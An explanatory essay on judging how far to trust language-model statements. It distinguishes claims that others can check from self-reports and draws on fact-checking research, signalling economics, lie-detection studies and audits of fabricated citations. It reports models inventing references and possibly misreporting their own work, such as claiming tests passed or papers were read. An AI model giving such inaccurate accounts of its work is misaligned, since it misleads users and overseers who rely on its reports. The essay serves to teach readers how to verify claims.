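# Checkability and trust in statements made by language models

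## What makes a statement checkable, and how to sort an answer

In a typical answer from a language model, some statements point to something other people can inspect, such as a published paper, a file or a mathematical proof, while others rest only on the model's word, such as a claim that it is confident or has considered both sides. One proposal is that readers should trust the first kind more, and that before deciding how far to believe a statement, they should ask what someone other than the model could inspect to show that it is false.

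A statement can pass that test and still be wrong. The essay *Epistemic Legibility*, which recommends a similar habit to readers of nonfiction, illustrates this with a figure for English GDP in 1700, supported by a method and a reference to tax records. The figure is easy to check but almost certainly false, since the essay's author made it up by banging on a keyboard. "Historically, England was rich" may well be true, but it gives a doubter nothing specific to check. "England was richer than France" is easier to check than that, but harder than the GDP figure.

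### How a model produces its sentences

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are numbers set by training on a very large body of writing, usually followed by more training on answers that people or programs scored well. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, trace the content of a translation or summary to the text the user supplied, and the content of an unaided answer to the parameters and so, indirectly, to the training data. Many products now also run searches or programs and add the results to the text that the model continues.

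A model produces a citation, a summary of a log and the sentence "I am sure" through this same loop. References are common in the training text, so a model can put an author, a year and a journal in the right places whether or not the paper exists. A log in the input makes an accurate summary much more likely but doesn't guarantee one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model states its confidence through the same text interface as its answer. The number it gives can be plausible without being a faithful estimate.

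These sentences differ in whether a reader can check them against something outside the text. A real paper has a publisher and library copies, and a test log comes from the program that ran the tests. "I am sure" ordinarily has nothing comparable to check it against. A citation can help a reader even when it played no part in producing the answer, and Shaier and colleagues ask only that the source support the answer.

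### The terms, and an invented answer

A *claim* is one statement in a model's output that can be true or false independently of the others. An *artifact* is something other than the model's own statements that another person can inspect, such as a paper, file, log, test result or proof. A claim is *checkable* if someone other than the model could use an identified artifact or procedure to show whether it is true or false, even if nobody has done so yet. A *self-report* is a claim about the model's own confidence, reasoning, intentions or other internal states. A claim is *partially verifiable* if a reader can check one part of it (that a cited paper exists) but another part is harder or impossible to check (that the paper supports the conclusion).

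The following answer is invented, and so is the paper in it. A clinic manager asks a model whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments, and also wants a script to calculate the clinic's own rate. The reply contains six claims:

- (A) Marlow and Reyes published a trial of reminders in 2021.
- (B) The trial found a 12% fall in missed appointments.
- (C) "I ran the script and all 14 tests passed."
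- (D) "I read every paper in full."
- (E) "I am 90% confident" that reminders work.
- (F) "I gave most weight to the randomised trials."

To sort such an answer, the reader first splits it into single claims. For each claim, the reader names the artifact or test that could show it false, asks who controls that artifact and how much effort the check would take, and then grades the claim.

### Splitting the answer into claims

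In a real reply, A and B would probably share a sentence, such as "Marlow and Reyes (2021) found a 12% fall." The paper could exist and report something else, so the two claims need separate lines. Automated fact-checkers also split text this way. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes "decompose-then-verify" as the dominant framework for long answers, in which one model splits the text, a search collects evidence for each piece, and another model labels the pieces. The paper's own splitter looks for anything verifiable in a sentence, rewrites the sentence so that it stands alone, notes relations such as cause or comparison, and then divides it.

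Shortening a claim can change its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. Shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim might be judged false because Smith opposes regulation of healthcare or AI. They suggest that missing context matters if adding it would change the verdict. Claim B needs the same care because, if patients used to miss 25% of appointments, a "12% fall" could mean a drop to 22%, or a drop of twelve percentage points to 13%.

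There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting a statement into smaller claims. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York could be split as far as "California exists". In tests by Magomere and colleagues, one older method produced about 23 pieces on average and another fewer than two. A workable rule for a human reader is to stop when two pieces would need the same check in the same source.

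Comparisons deserve a separate entry when a reader sorts an answer. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which an AI agent reports a test score of 58.1 against an earlier method's 52.3, a gain of 5.8 points. Both numbers match the records, but the scores come from different versions of the test data, so the gain means little. A reader who checked only the numbers would miss that.

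### Naming the artifact and asking who controls it

The second step works only if the answer names something specific enough to inspect, such as a results table in a named paper rather than "the literature". *The account is not the artifact*, a practical guide for people who hand work to AI, suggests having the model draw up the list and mark every row that rests on its own prior reasoning. That may save some typing, but the list is still model output, so the reader still has to open the items.

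Control matters because, as Qian and Ge stress, the system under review often produces the citations, logs and notes that a reviewer relies on. It may shape them to look trustworthy, whether by accident, through training or by design. For claim C, the log's value as evidence depends on which program wrote it. A file that the test software wrote and the model could not edit is decent evidence. If the model merely typed "14 passed" into its reply, it has only repeated its claim. Qian and Ge count the effort of checking as the work of making a claim checkable, running the check, and establishing that the check itself deserves trust.

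| Claim | What someone could inspect | Who controls it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The paper exists | Journal site or library catalogue | Publisher, libraries | Checkable in minutes |
| B. It found a 12% fall | The paper's results; the trial data | Publisher; the trial's researchers | Partially verifiable: the printed figure is easy to check, the real effect hard |
| C. The script ran and 14 tests passed | The original log; a fresh run | Whoever operates the software; the reader, for a fresh run | Checkable with access to the files |
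| D. It read every paper in full | Record of the documents loaded | Whoever operates the software | Open to refutation, hard to confirm |
| E. It is 90% confident | Results of many such statements | Anyone who collects them | Self-report, testable in bulk |
| F. It gave most weight to randomised trials | Nothing, in ordinary use | Nobody | Self-report |

For C, running the tests would show that they pass now, but not that the model ran them earlier, which is also part of the claim.

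D and E are hard to sort into only two categories. D sounds like a self-report because reading seems to happen inside the model. But the surrounding software may keep a record of the documents it loaded, and if that record holds only the abstracts of three papers, D is false. A record showing every paper in full would not prove D true, because text can be in a model's input without affecting the answer.

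E has the opposite problem. No single outcome at the clinic can refute it, since 90% confidence allows for being wrong one time in ten. But someone could collect a hundred answers that the model gave at 90% confidence and count how many were right. If only sixty were, readers should not trust the model's 90% figure. This count tests the model's stated confidence in general, not this particular statement. E also claims that reminders work, which the manager can investigate without considering the percentage.

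F is the purest self-report of the six. Researchers might learn something about F by rerunning the model without the randomised trials, but the manager probably can't do that. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) asks both whether such statements match what the model does and whether they arise because they are true.

A grade describes how checkable a claim is. The result of a check is separate from the grade and needs more options than true or false. The instructions for checking citations in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, allow "supported", "partial", "contradicted" and "insufficient material", and do not count failure to obtain a source as a contradiction.

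Checking a claim often leaves it unsettled. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had people compare 320 claims from model answers with search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135, about 42%. Some of those claims were too general to check, such as one about an unnamed "systematic review". For others, no source confirmed the connection between the claim's parts. A reader who treats unconfirmed claims as false will therefore reject many true ones. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built a deliberately cautious program that traces numbers in AI-written papers to the files behind them. Human annotators could trace most of the numbers that the program had failed to certify.

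### Checkable by whom

Claim C is easy to check for a programmer with the files open, but closer to testimony for a manager who has never run a script. Similarly, a claim that rests on a paywalled paper or a log kept on a company's servers can be checked only by readers with access. So a claim's grade depends on who is reading it and how much time they have.

Even specialists can find it hard to check statements in their own fields. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify AI-written research reports on questions from their fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. Working without assistance, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. One report can contain hundreds of verifiable statements, and a single hard one can take hours to check. In a pilot, people were slower and less accurate when they checked claims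 even slightly outside their specialty, such as in another branch of language-model research.

The specialists did much better when they reviewed verdicts and reasons that AI agents had prepared. Over several rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same claims again, but the result suggests that laying out the evidence can make a claim considerably easier for the same reader to check.

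### Statements that fit neither kind

Readers can check some claims using only the text. For example, "a drop from 25% to 22% is a 12% fall" needs no source, because anyone can do the division, and the arithmetic holds whoever wrote it. Readers can check the logic of a longer argument in the same way, though its premises may still need outside evidence.

The forum post *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* proposes that AI reports present exact quotations from primary sources and label the model's inferences separately. One commenter objected that this suits only facts already stated explicitly, and has no obvious equivalent when a user wants explanation, synthesis or original reasoning. The post's author conceded that these are most of what people want from language models, and suggested checking the finished synthesis against its sources. That check would catch a misquoted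 premise, but it seems less likely to catch a bad inference from good premises.

A prediction such as "reminders will cut your missed appointments next year" can't be checked yet, because there is no record to check it against. It can be checked later only if it names a measure and a date, which "things should improve" does not.

Value judgements, such as "the clinic should put patients' convenience ahead of cost", are not checkable. Fact-checking tools generally skip them, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) also excludes personal experiences, hypotheticals, advice and instructions. The number of checkable claims left depends heavily on the kind of text. Song and colleagues found about two verifiable claims per sentence in model-written biographies and almost none in stories.

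The boundary between checkable and uncheckable statements is a matter of judgement. Huang and colleagues classed "China's Olympic success has been remarkable since 1980s" as non-verifiable because of the word "remarkable", even though strong facts support it. Three annotators working with Metropolitansky and Larson marked which sentences contained factual claims. Their agreement in the first practice round was 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Discussion and practice raised it to 0.72. For value claims, Qian and Ge think a record can show where a judgement came from and whether someone followed the agreed procedure, but not whether the judgement is right. The lack of an artifact doesn't count against a value judgement, but the manager has to weigh the reasons for it, as with advice from a colleague.

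### The difference from verificationism

The proposal resembles a doctrine of the Vienna Circle, a group of early twentieth-century philosophers who rejected metaphysics using what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* describes as an empiricist criterion of meaningfulness. A. J. Ayer brought the movement's ideas, known as logical positivism, to English readers in *Language, Truth, and Logic*, published in 1936 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Alfred Jules Ayer*). On Ayer's account, a sentence states a fact for someone only if that person knows which observations would lead them to accept or reject it. He held that any other sentence, unless it is a tautology, is a pseudo-proposition without literal meaning.

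The advice to readers of AI answers allows that a statement they can't check may still be meaningful. "I gave most weight to the randomised trials" is meaningful and may be true, but the manager has little evidence to judge it by. Ayer, as EBSCO's *Language, Truth, and Logic by Alfred Jules Ayer* recounts, distinguished verifiability in practice from verifiability in principle, and a sentence that nobody can yet test might still qualify as meaningful. But a check that is possible only in principle is not much help to someone deciding what to believe this afternoon.

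A rule about where to place trust succeeds if people who follow it end up with fewer false beliefs. It therefore avoids a well-known objection to verificationism, which is that the principle fails its own test because it is neither a tautology nor something that observation could confirm. The rule is closer to Karl Popper's criterion of falsifiability. Popper used the criterion to separate science from metaphysics but, as the online notes *Logical Positivism* note, did not call metaphysics meaningless.

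### How the idea entered AI work

In AI, the call for verifiable claims first concerned companies. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that published ethics principles gave outsiders no way to tell whether AI developers followed them. They wanted developers to make falsifiable statements whose likelihood could be judged from evidence and arguments, and they expected that some statements could be established with more certainty than others. They drew partly on safety engineering, where the builders of a nuclear power plant, for example, state a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that links the two.

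Work on the models' own statements soon followed. By 2022 Menick and colleagues had built a system that supported its answers with material from a search engine. In 2023 Shaier and colleagues proposed going further by having models cite the parts of their training data that back up an answer, much as teachers ask students to name their sources. They also warned that readers tend to trust a text more when it has citations and seldom look them up. The same year, Rashkin and colleagues formally defined when a statement counts as attributable to an identified source.

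The original request to companies has had modest results. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims from the public disclosures of 12 model developers and found that 21% were directly verifiable using only the information released with them.

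## Whether a claim deserves more trust before anyone has checked it

Suppose the clinic manager has no time to look anything up. Given time, the manager could check the trial cited in the answer, but not the model's statement that it gave most weight to randomised trials. Does being checkable alone make the claim about the trial more believable before anyone reads the paper?

A checkable claim might deserve more trust for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is that somebody checked the claim and it passed. The other is that the speaker risked being found wrong. People who know that a statement is false have a motive to keep it vague, so a speaker who names a paper, a date or a witness is probably not making it up. Few people would deny that a passed check is evidence, even if some checks mislead. The argument from risk is more doubtful, and it is the only one available to a manager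 who never opens the cited paper.

### How far a citation should move belief

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, states when a citation should count. For a claim that comes with a citation, it takes this form:

odds that the claim is true = odds before seeing the citation × (share of true claims with a citation ÷ share of false claims with a citation)

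A citation should raise a reader's trust in an unchecked claim only if true claims carry citations more often than false ones do. For example, suppose that 700 of every 1,000 claims a model makes on some subject are true, so the chance that any one claim is true is 0.70. If 80% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones carry a citation, then 560 true claims and 180 false ones are cited. The chance that a cited claim is true is therefore 560 in 740, or about 0.76.

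| True claims with a citation | False claims with a citation | Belief in a cited claim, starting from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.76 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.70 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.90 |

If true and false claims carry citations equally often, a citation gives no reason to trust a claim more or less. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral, meaning that it is equally likely whatever the truth is. If false claims carry citations more often than true ones, a citation is a reason to trust the claim less.

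With the original figures, the probability that an uncited claim is true falls to 0.54. A reader who discarded every uncited claim would discard 140 true claims along with 120 false ones.

Now suppose the reader checks the cited claims, using a check that 99% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones pass. Belief in a claim rises from 0.76 to about 0.97 if it passes and drops to about 0.03 if it fails. If the citation had not affected belief, leaving it at 0.70 before the check, a pass would still have raised it to 0.96. On these figures, nearly all the gain comes from the check, and the citation matters mostly because it gives the reader something to check.

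### Why true claims might come with more evidence

The arithmetic doesn't explain why the shares should differ. For human speakers, economists explain the difference by self-interest, and their explanation depends heavily on whether the speaker can get away with lying.

In *cheap talk*, the speaker can make any statement without effort or penalty, and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

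Suppose an adviser knows a product's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and wants the client to rate it 0.1 too high. Exact reports can't work, because the adviser would inflate them and the client would learn to discount them. The words "low" and "high" can work if the line between them falls at 0.3. A client who hears "low" guesses 0.15, and one who hears "high" guesses 0.65. When the true quality is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like the client to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both, so advisers on either side of the line have no reason to switch words. If the adviser wanted to exaggerate by more than 0.25, no information would get through. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full revelation is possible when the two sides want the same thing, while talk between pure opponents conveys no information.

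A statement that nobody can check may still be informative if the speaker knows the truth and has little reason to slant it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a seller who can stay silent but can't lie. The seller offers closed boxes that could each hold zero to 100 apples, and labels one of them "at least six". A buyer can work out that it holds exactly six, since with seven the seller would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that a label allows, the seller does best to give the exact number. Once sellers with full boxes say so, buyers expect less of a silent seller, so a seller with 99 apples has a reason to disclose too, and then a seller with 98, and so on down. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

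Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but cannot misreport them. It holds if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information.

Under these conditions a buyer can reasonably believe a label before counting the apples, but the conditions are demanding. The seller has to know what is in the box, and buyers have to know that the seller knows. Counting the apples afterwards has to be easy, and the seller has to face a penalty for a false label, through a guarantee or a law against fraud. Grossman remarks that buyers would treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. The statement also has to be specific. A doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is not specific enough, because nobody can settle what "best" means.

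Grossman's argument does not require repeat business. He assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to make concealment as tempting as possible.

Most real speakers can lie, but at some cost. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives random tax audits and the labour of falsifying accounts as examples. In this model the cost grows with the size of the lie, and as a result almost every speaker claims to be somewhat better than they are, and listeners discount accordingly. Claims move closer to the truth as the cost of lying rises, while a falling cost leads to extreme exaggeration and more speakers making the same top claims. So how much trust an unchecked citation deserves depends partly on the speaker's cost of inventing one.

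### What a novice can learn from an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how a novice can decide whether to trust an expert. A novice can't assess most of what an expert says, and Goldman calls such statements esoteric for that person. The novice can assess other statements, and whether a statement is esoteric can change over time. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse is esoteric when the astronomer makes it, but on the predicted day anyone can check it by looking at the sky. A record of successful predictions gives the novice some reason to trust the astronomer's other statements, including those the novice will never be able to test.

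Goldman applied the same ratio of probabilities to agreement between experts. If a disciple would repeat the master's opinion whether or not it was true, the disciple's agreement is no additional evidence for that opinion.

The novice's trust here rests on checks that somebody made of other statements. Those checks justify trusting an unchecked statement only as far as getting it right depends on the same competence. Twenty correct references from a model are a decent reason to expect the next one to exist, but not much reason to believe that the model gave most weight to randomised trials, because a model could get every reference right and still misdescribe how it used them.

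### What liars do when someone might check

Psychologists have tested the argument from risk directly, in research on lie detection. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher introduced the *Verifiability Approach*, which starts from what Nahari and Nisin (2019), in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, call the liar's dilemma. A liar wants to give details because detailed stories sound honest, but an investigator might follow them up. The liar can avoid this risk by giving details that nobody can check. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, contrast a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen with one who says she was on the number 25 bus. Researchers count a detail as checkable if, for example, it involves a named person, a camera recording, a phone call or a receipt.

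Truth tellers give more checkable details than liars, as predicted, but the difference is modest. Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, pooled 20 comparisons covering 1,532 people and found an effect size of g = 0.42, which means that the two groups' averages were 0.42 standard deviations apart. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, report the same figure and say it comes from 14 studies. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen truth teller has about a 62% chance of giving more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

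Under the same assumption, about 58% of truth tellers and 42% of liars would score above a cut-off halfway between the two averages. By Bayes' rule, a score above the cut-off should then raise a starting belief of 0.70 to about 0.77, almost exactly the result that the invented citation rates of 80% and 60% gave.

Independent evidence helps distinguish lies from truth better than the Verifiability Approach does. Vrij and colleagues compare that approach with a technique in which the interviewer already holds independent evidence and reveals it gradually. In eight studies of the technique, liars' statements fitted the evidence much less well than truth tellers' did, with an effect size of 1.06. Vrij and colleagues suggest that lies may be easier to detect when there is something to compare a statement with, but they add that researchers designed those experiments around the technique, which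 could account for some of its advantage.

### Telling people that someone will check

Warning speakers that their statements may be checked makes the difference larger. Vrij and colleagues put the effect at 0.80 when interviewers ask people to include details that an investigator could verify. Harvey, Vrij and colleagues (2017) found in *Applying the verifiability approach to insurance claims settings* that such a warning raised the accuracy of lie detection from roughly chance to around 80%.

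In an Italian experiment, the improvement came from the people telling the truth. Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, asked 410 people to write to their doctor about a COVID-19 infection. Half had had one, and half had to invent it. A warning that someone might verify the details raised the honest writers' average from 4.66 checkable details to 10.96. The pretenders stayed at about 2.3, although those who were warned wrote more details overall, 15 against 9. They added details that nobody could check, much as the liar's dilemma predicts. The warning helped because only the honest writers had test results and doctor's visits to add.

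That pattern does not always hold. Ribatti and colleagues describe earlier work by Boskovic and colleagues in which pretenders who had been warned invented false checkable details and wrote longer statements than honest patients. Ribatti and colleagues also did not verify anything themselves, so they would have counted an invented doctor's visit as a checkable detail.

### How solid the human evidence is

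In the best-known positive experiment, some students stole an exam and then wrote an alibi, while others went about their normal business on campus and described what they had done. When students were warned that their statements might be checked, the effect size for checkable details was 1.14. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated this condition with 72 people, following a plan published in advance, and found an effect of 0.50, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.98. The total number of details, checkable or not, separated the groups better, at 0.80, and it also did so in the original data. It is therefore unclear whether checkability adds anything beyond the amount of detail.

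Only 46% of the participants thought anyone was likely to check their statements. That weakens the experiment as a test of deterrence, though it is hard to make students in a laboratory believe that someone will check, because they know nobody will look at the camera footage.

Nahari (2023) defends the approach in *Meta-Research Perspectives on Verbal Lie Detection*. Laboratories code statements differently (some count an unnamed friend as a checkable witness and others don't), and Nahari argues that a replication has to use the original coding scheme. This argument is weaker against Verschuere and colleagues, who developed their scheme in long discussions with the original experiment's first author. Nahari's other argument seems stronger. Richness of detail stops working as a cue once liars learn that it matters and add details on purpose, so a larger effect in the laboratory doesn't make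 it the better cue in practice.

A second pooled analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), found an effect of 0.49 across 28 comparisons. The effect was larger for alibis and smaller when people had an incentive to seem credible, which is a problem for using the approach on motivated liars. Neither analysis found that liars give more uncheckable details than truth tellers. Nahari now says the approach never supported a prediction about uncheckable details, but Nahari and Nisin wrote in 2019 that liars inflate their accounts with them.

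Brennen and Magnussen point out that most of the studies were small, that the method's originators co-wrote many of those with the largest effects, and that nobody had yet shown the method working in the field. They think it is too early for police to use it. Liars do seem to avoid checkable details, but the tendency is too weak to settle any single case.

### Which assumptions hold for a language model

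For a language model even that weak tendency needs a fresh argument, because the mechanism behind it depends on facts about human liars.

A liar who invents a bus journey may face a penalty if the driver denies it. When a reader discovers that a model's reference is fabricated, ordinarily nothing happens to the model, and its parameters stay the same. Discovery is also unlikely if readers seldom look up citations, as Shaier and colleagues warned. Inventing a reference takes the model no more effort than giving a real one, so what Kartik calls the cost of lying is close to zero. Adding "I will check every source" to the request may change the output, but there is no reason to assume that it has the same effect as it had on the Italian letters, because the human pretenders ran short of safe details and a model can keep supplying plausible journal names.

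People also learn from being caught giving a bad citation. A model in ordinary use starts each conversation with no record of whether its earlier citations were correct, unless the product stores notes and gives them to the model.

Knowledge is perhaps the most important difference. Grossman's seller knows how many apples are in the box, and a liar knows which parts of the story are false, so both can choose what to expose. A model that gets a reference wrong may have nothing in its computation that marks the reference as wrong, in which case it can't selectively hold back false references. Similarly, the Verifiability Approach can't distinguish a witness who sincerely misremembers the number of a bus from one who remembers it correctly, because both volunteer the number equally freely. Many false statements by models may be closer to this witness's mistake than to a lie.

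A missing source is also weaker evidence against a model's claim than a missing label is against a seller's goods. In Grossman's market, buyers can infer that an unlabelled box is empty, because any seller with apples would have said so. But a model may omit a source because the product has no search function, or because the user asked for a short answer.

Reputation belongs mainly to the developer, which can lose customers over fabricated references and remembers past complaints. But the developer knows at most how often its model is wrong on average, not whether a particular answer is wrong. If unravelling works anywhere here, it should push developers with low error rates to publish those rates in a form that outsiders can verify. The low share of directly verifiable claims in Chaudhury's audit suggests that this pressure is weak so far.

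### Training in place of deterrence

A penalty can shape behaviour even if the speaker doesn't fear it at the time. If a checker opened each cited source during training and lowered the score whenever the source was missing or failed to back the claim, training would shift the model's parameters towards answers that survive such checks. The finished model could then attach citations to false claims less often, even with no memory of past checks and no expectation of new ones. In Bayesian terms, a citation supports a claim if true claims carry citations more often than false ones, whether fear or training produced the difference. If training had cut the share of false claims that carry citations from 60% to 20%, while leaving the share for true claims at 80%, a citation alone would justify a belief of 0.90 in the claim.

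Whether this happened depends on what the checker did. A checker that rewards the presence of a citation without opening it gives the model the same reason to add citations to false claims as to true ones. If the shares of true and false claims with citations both rose to 95%, a citation would leave the reader's estimate at 0.70. The penalties must also have applied to claims like the one in question. A model that learned to cite medical trials accurately because medical specialists graded those answers may still cite case law inaccurately.

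A reader usually can't find out whether the graders who rated a model's answers during training opened the sources it cited. But someone can check a sample of the model's claims on a subject, some with citations and some without, and compare the share of each that is true. If the cited claims are true no more often, a citation from that model on that subject is no reason to trust a claim until somebody opens the source. The comparison needs repeating when the developer releases a new version, since further training can change either share.

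## Finding out whether a cited source exists

According to claim A in the clinic manager's answer, Marlow and Reyes published a trial of reminders in 2021. Readers are supposed to trust this kind of claim more, but the paper does not exist. A *fabricated citation*, a reference to a work that does not exist, is the clearest example of why a claim should not be trusted just because it looks checkable.

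In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a citation that an AI model made up. It lists an article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz on single-session interventions for mental health, on pages 351–378 of volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The article does not exist, but Schleider has published on that subject, Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider, and the volume matches the year. The DOI, the permanent code that a publisher assigns to an article, begins the way that journal's DOIs do, but it does not link to anything.

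### How a model composes a reference

A language model without a search tool writes a reference piece by piece, each likely given the pieces before it, without checking the finished reference against a list of real papers. If asked for a trial of appointment reminders, it might produce surnames that often appear near the subject, then a recent year, then title words such as "text-message" and "randomised", then a journal that publishes such trials.

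Generating a reference word by word works well for a famous paper, because the training text repeats the reference so often that there is little doubt about the next word. For an obscure paper, many continuations are about equally likely, and the model still picks one. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a finding that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a work's citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 helps roughly as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Accuracy also depends on the subject. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on mental health. The model fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

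Models are most likely to make mistakes in the arbitrary details of a reference. When they cite real works, they get the title right most often and the DOI least often, and they also get volume and page numbers wrong. The subject of a work suggests words for its title, but the last digits of a DOI can't be worked out from the rest of the reference. If the training text barely mentions a work, the model may get the title wrong too.

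The same invented author names can recur. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, describes non-existent researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appearing in the academic record. Recognising a real researcher's name doesn't confirm that a paper exists either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that when the names on a non-existent paper match real people, those people tend to be unusually prominent.

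### How often models invent references

Naser asked ten models for references in four fields, without letting them search, and looked up the resulting 69,557 references in three databases. The share of references that failed this check ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini had a lower failure rate than OpenAI's previous small model (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 had a higher one than its predecessor (48.8%). For all ten models, references failed more often when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for foundational work, as one would expect if rarely mentioned papers are the problem.

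These rates are probably somewhat too high, because 8 of 75 rejected references turned out to be real on a second check. Most of the ten models were small and cheap, and their makers have since released newer ones.

Search tools reduce invented references most when ordinary code, rather than the model, copies each reference from a database record. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, examined the academic search tools Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. Earlier studies and Tay's test of 100 references indicate that such tools almost never invent a paper. They still pass on mistakes from the databases they search, and they may cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

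If a product only adds search results to the model's input, the model can still write the reference itself and may invent one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put the hallucination rate of legal research tools that use retrieval at 17% to 33%, although that figure also covers wrong statements of law and real cases cited for things they don't establish.

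### Looking for Marlow and Reyes

To check claim A, the manager first needs the full reference, including the title, journal and DOI. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) checked 9,281 references from 50 survey papers in an order that a person can also follow by hand.

The manager starts by entering the DOI at doi.org and reading the title that comes up, because a working DOI may belong to another paper. İlter found 30 references to real works whose identifiers led somewhere else. Two fabricated references carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science use arXiv to post papers before peer review.

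Next, the manager searches for the title in more than one index, since each has gaps. Crossref, OpenAlex and PubMed are free to search. A bare entry in Google Scholar is weak evidence, because Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that exist only because other papers cite the title.

If a similar title turns up, the manager compares the authors, year and journal. Nine of the 13 fabrications that İlter found were recombinations of real material. One named Lin, Chen and Liu as the authors and described "ContrastiveMix" as a long conference paper on understanding speech. The real ContrastiveMix is a short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang on a different problem. A reader who searched only for the name would find a genuine paper and might not check further.

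If the paper isn't in the indexes, the manager can check the journal's contents page for the cited volume. This is the most informative step, because a journal's list of its articles is nearly complete. If another article is on the cited pages, the paper doesn't exist as cited.

| What the manager finds | What to record |
|---|---|
| One paper that matches on title, authors, year and journal | Exists |
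| One real paper, cited with a wrong digit, year or initial | Exists, with a faulty reference |
| Parts that belong to different real papers, or a journal issue without the article | Probably fabricated |
| Nothing, after every search ran properly | Not found |
| A search that failed, or a journal the manager can't open | Not checked |

To separate a formatting error from an invention, the manager can ask whether the reference could have come from a single real work. Naddaf and Quill describe a borderline case. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference placed it in *Nature*, with a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors blamed a chatbot's suggestion, and the journal corrected the reference to cite the preprint,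 which was possible only because the preprint existed.

### Why "not found" is a separate result

İlter's study shows why the last two rows matter. Its first version, in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the references in the survey papers led nowhere. İlter rechecked the figure after a reader's question and withdrew it in November. The original program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined DOIs to the words after them, and had labelled the broken codes as hallucinations. Using the source files instead, İlter found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 references that the first version had called phantoms. One person made the final judgements, with help from an AI model, so the exact count may be off, but it is very unlikely to be off by enough to support the original figure.

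Even a careful search misses many real works. After İlter's second automated pass, 138 references had still not been found, but only 7 of them were fabricated. Most of the others were genuine papers, blog posts and reports. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found a similarly low proportion, with 30 confirmed fabrications among 464 suspicious references.

A reference that can't be found is more likely to be invented if it came from a source that often invents references. Suppose a search fails to find 2% of real papers and 95% of invented ones. In a published paper from a field where one reference in 1,000 is invented, a reference that the search doesn't find has only about a 5% chance of being invented. In a list from a chatbot that invents one reference in five, the chance is about 92%. The manager's reference came from a chatbot, so the manager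 can reasonably disbelieve claim A if a thorough search finds nothing.

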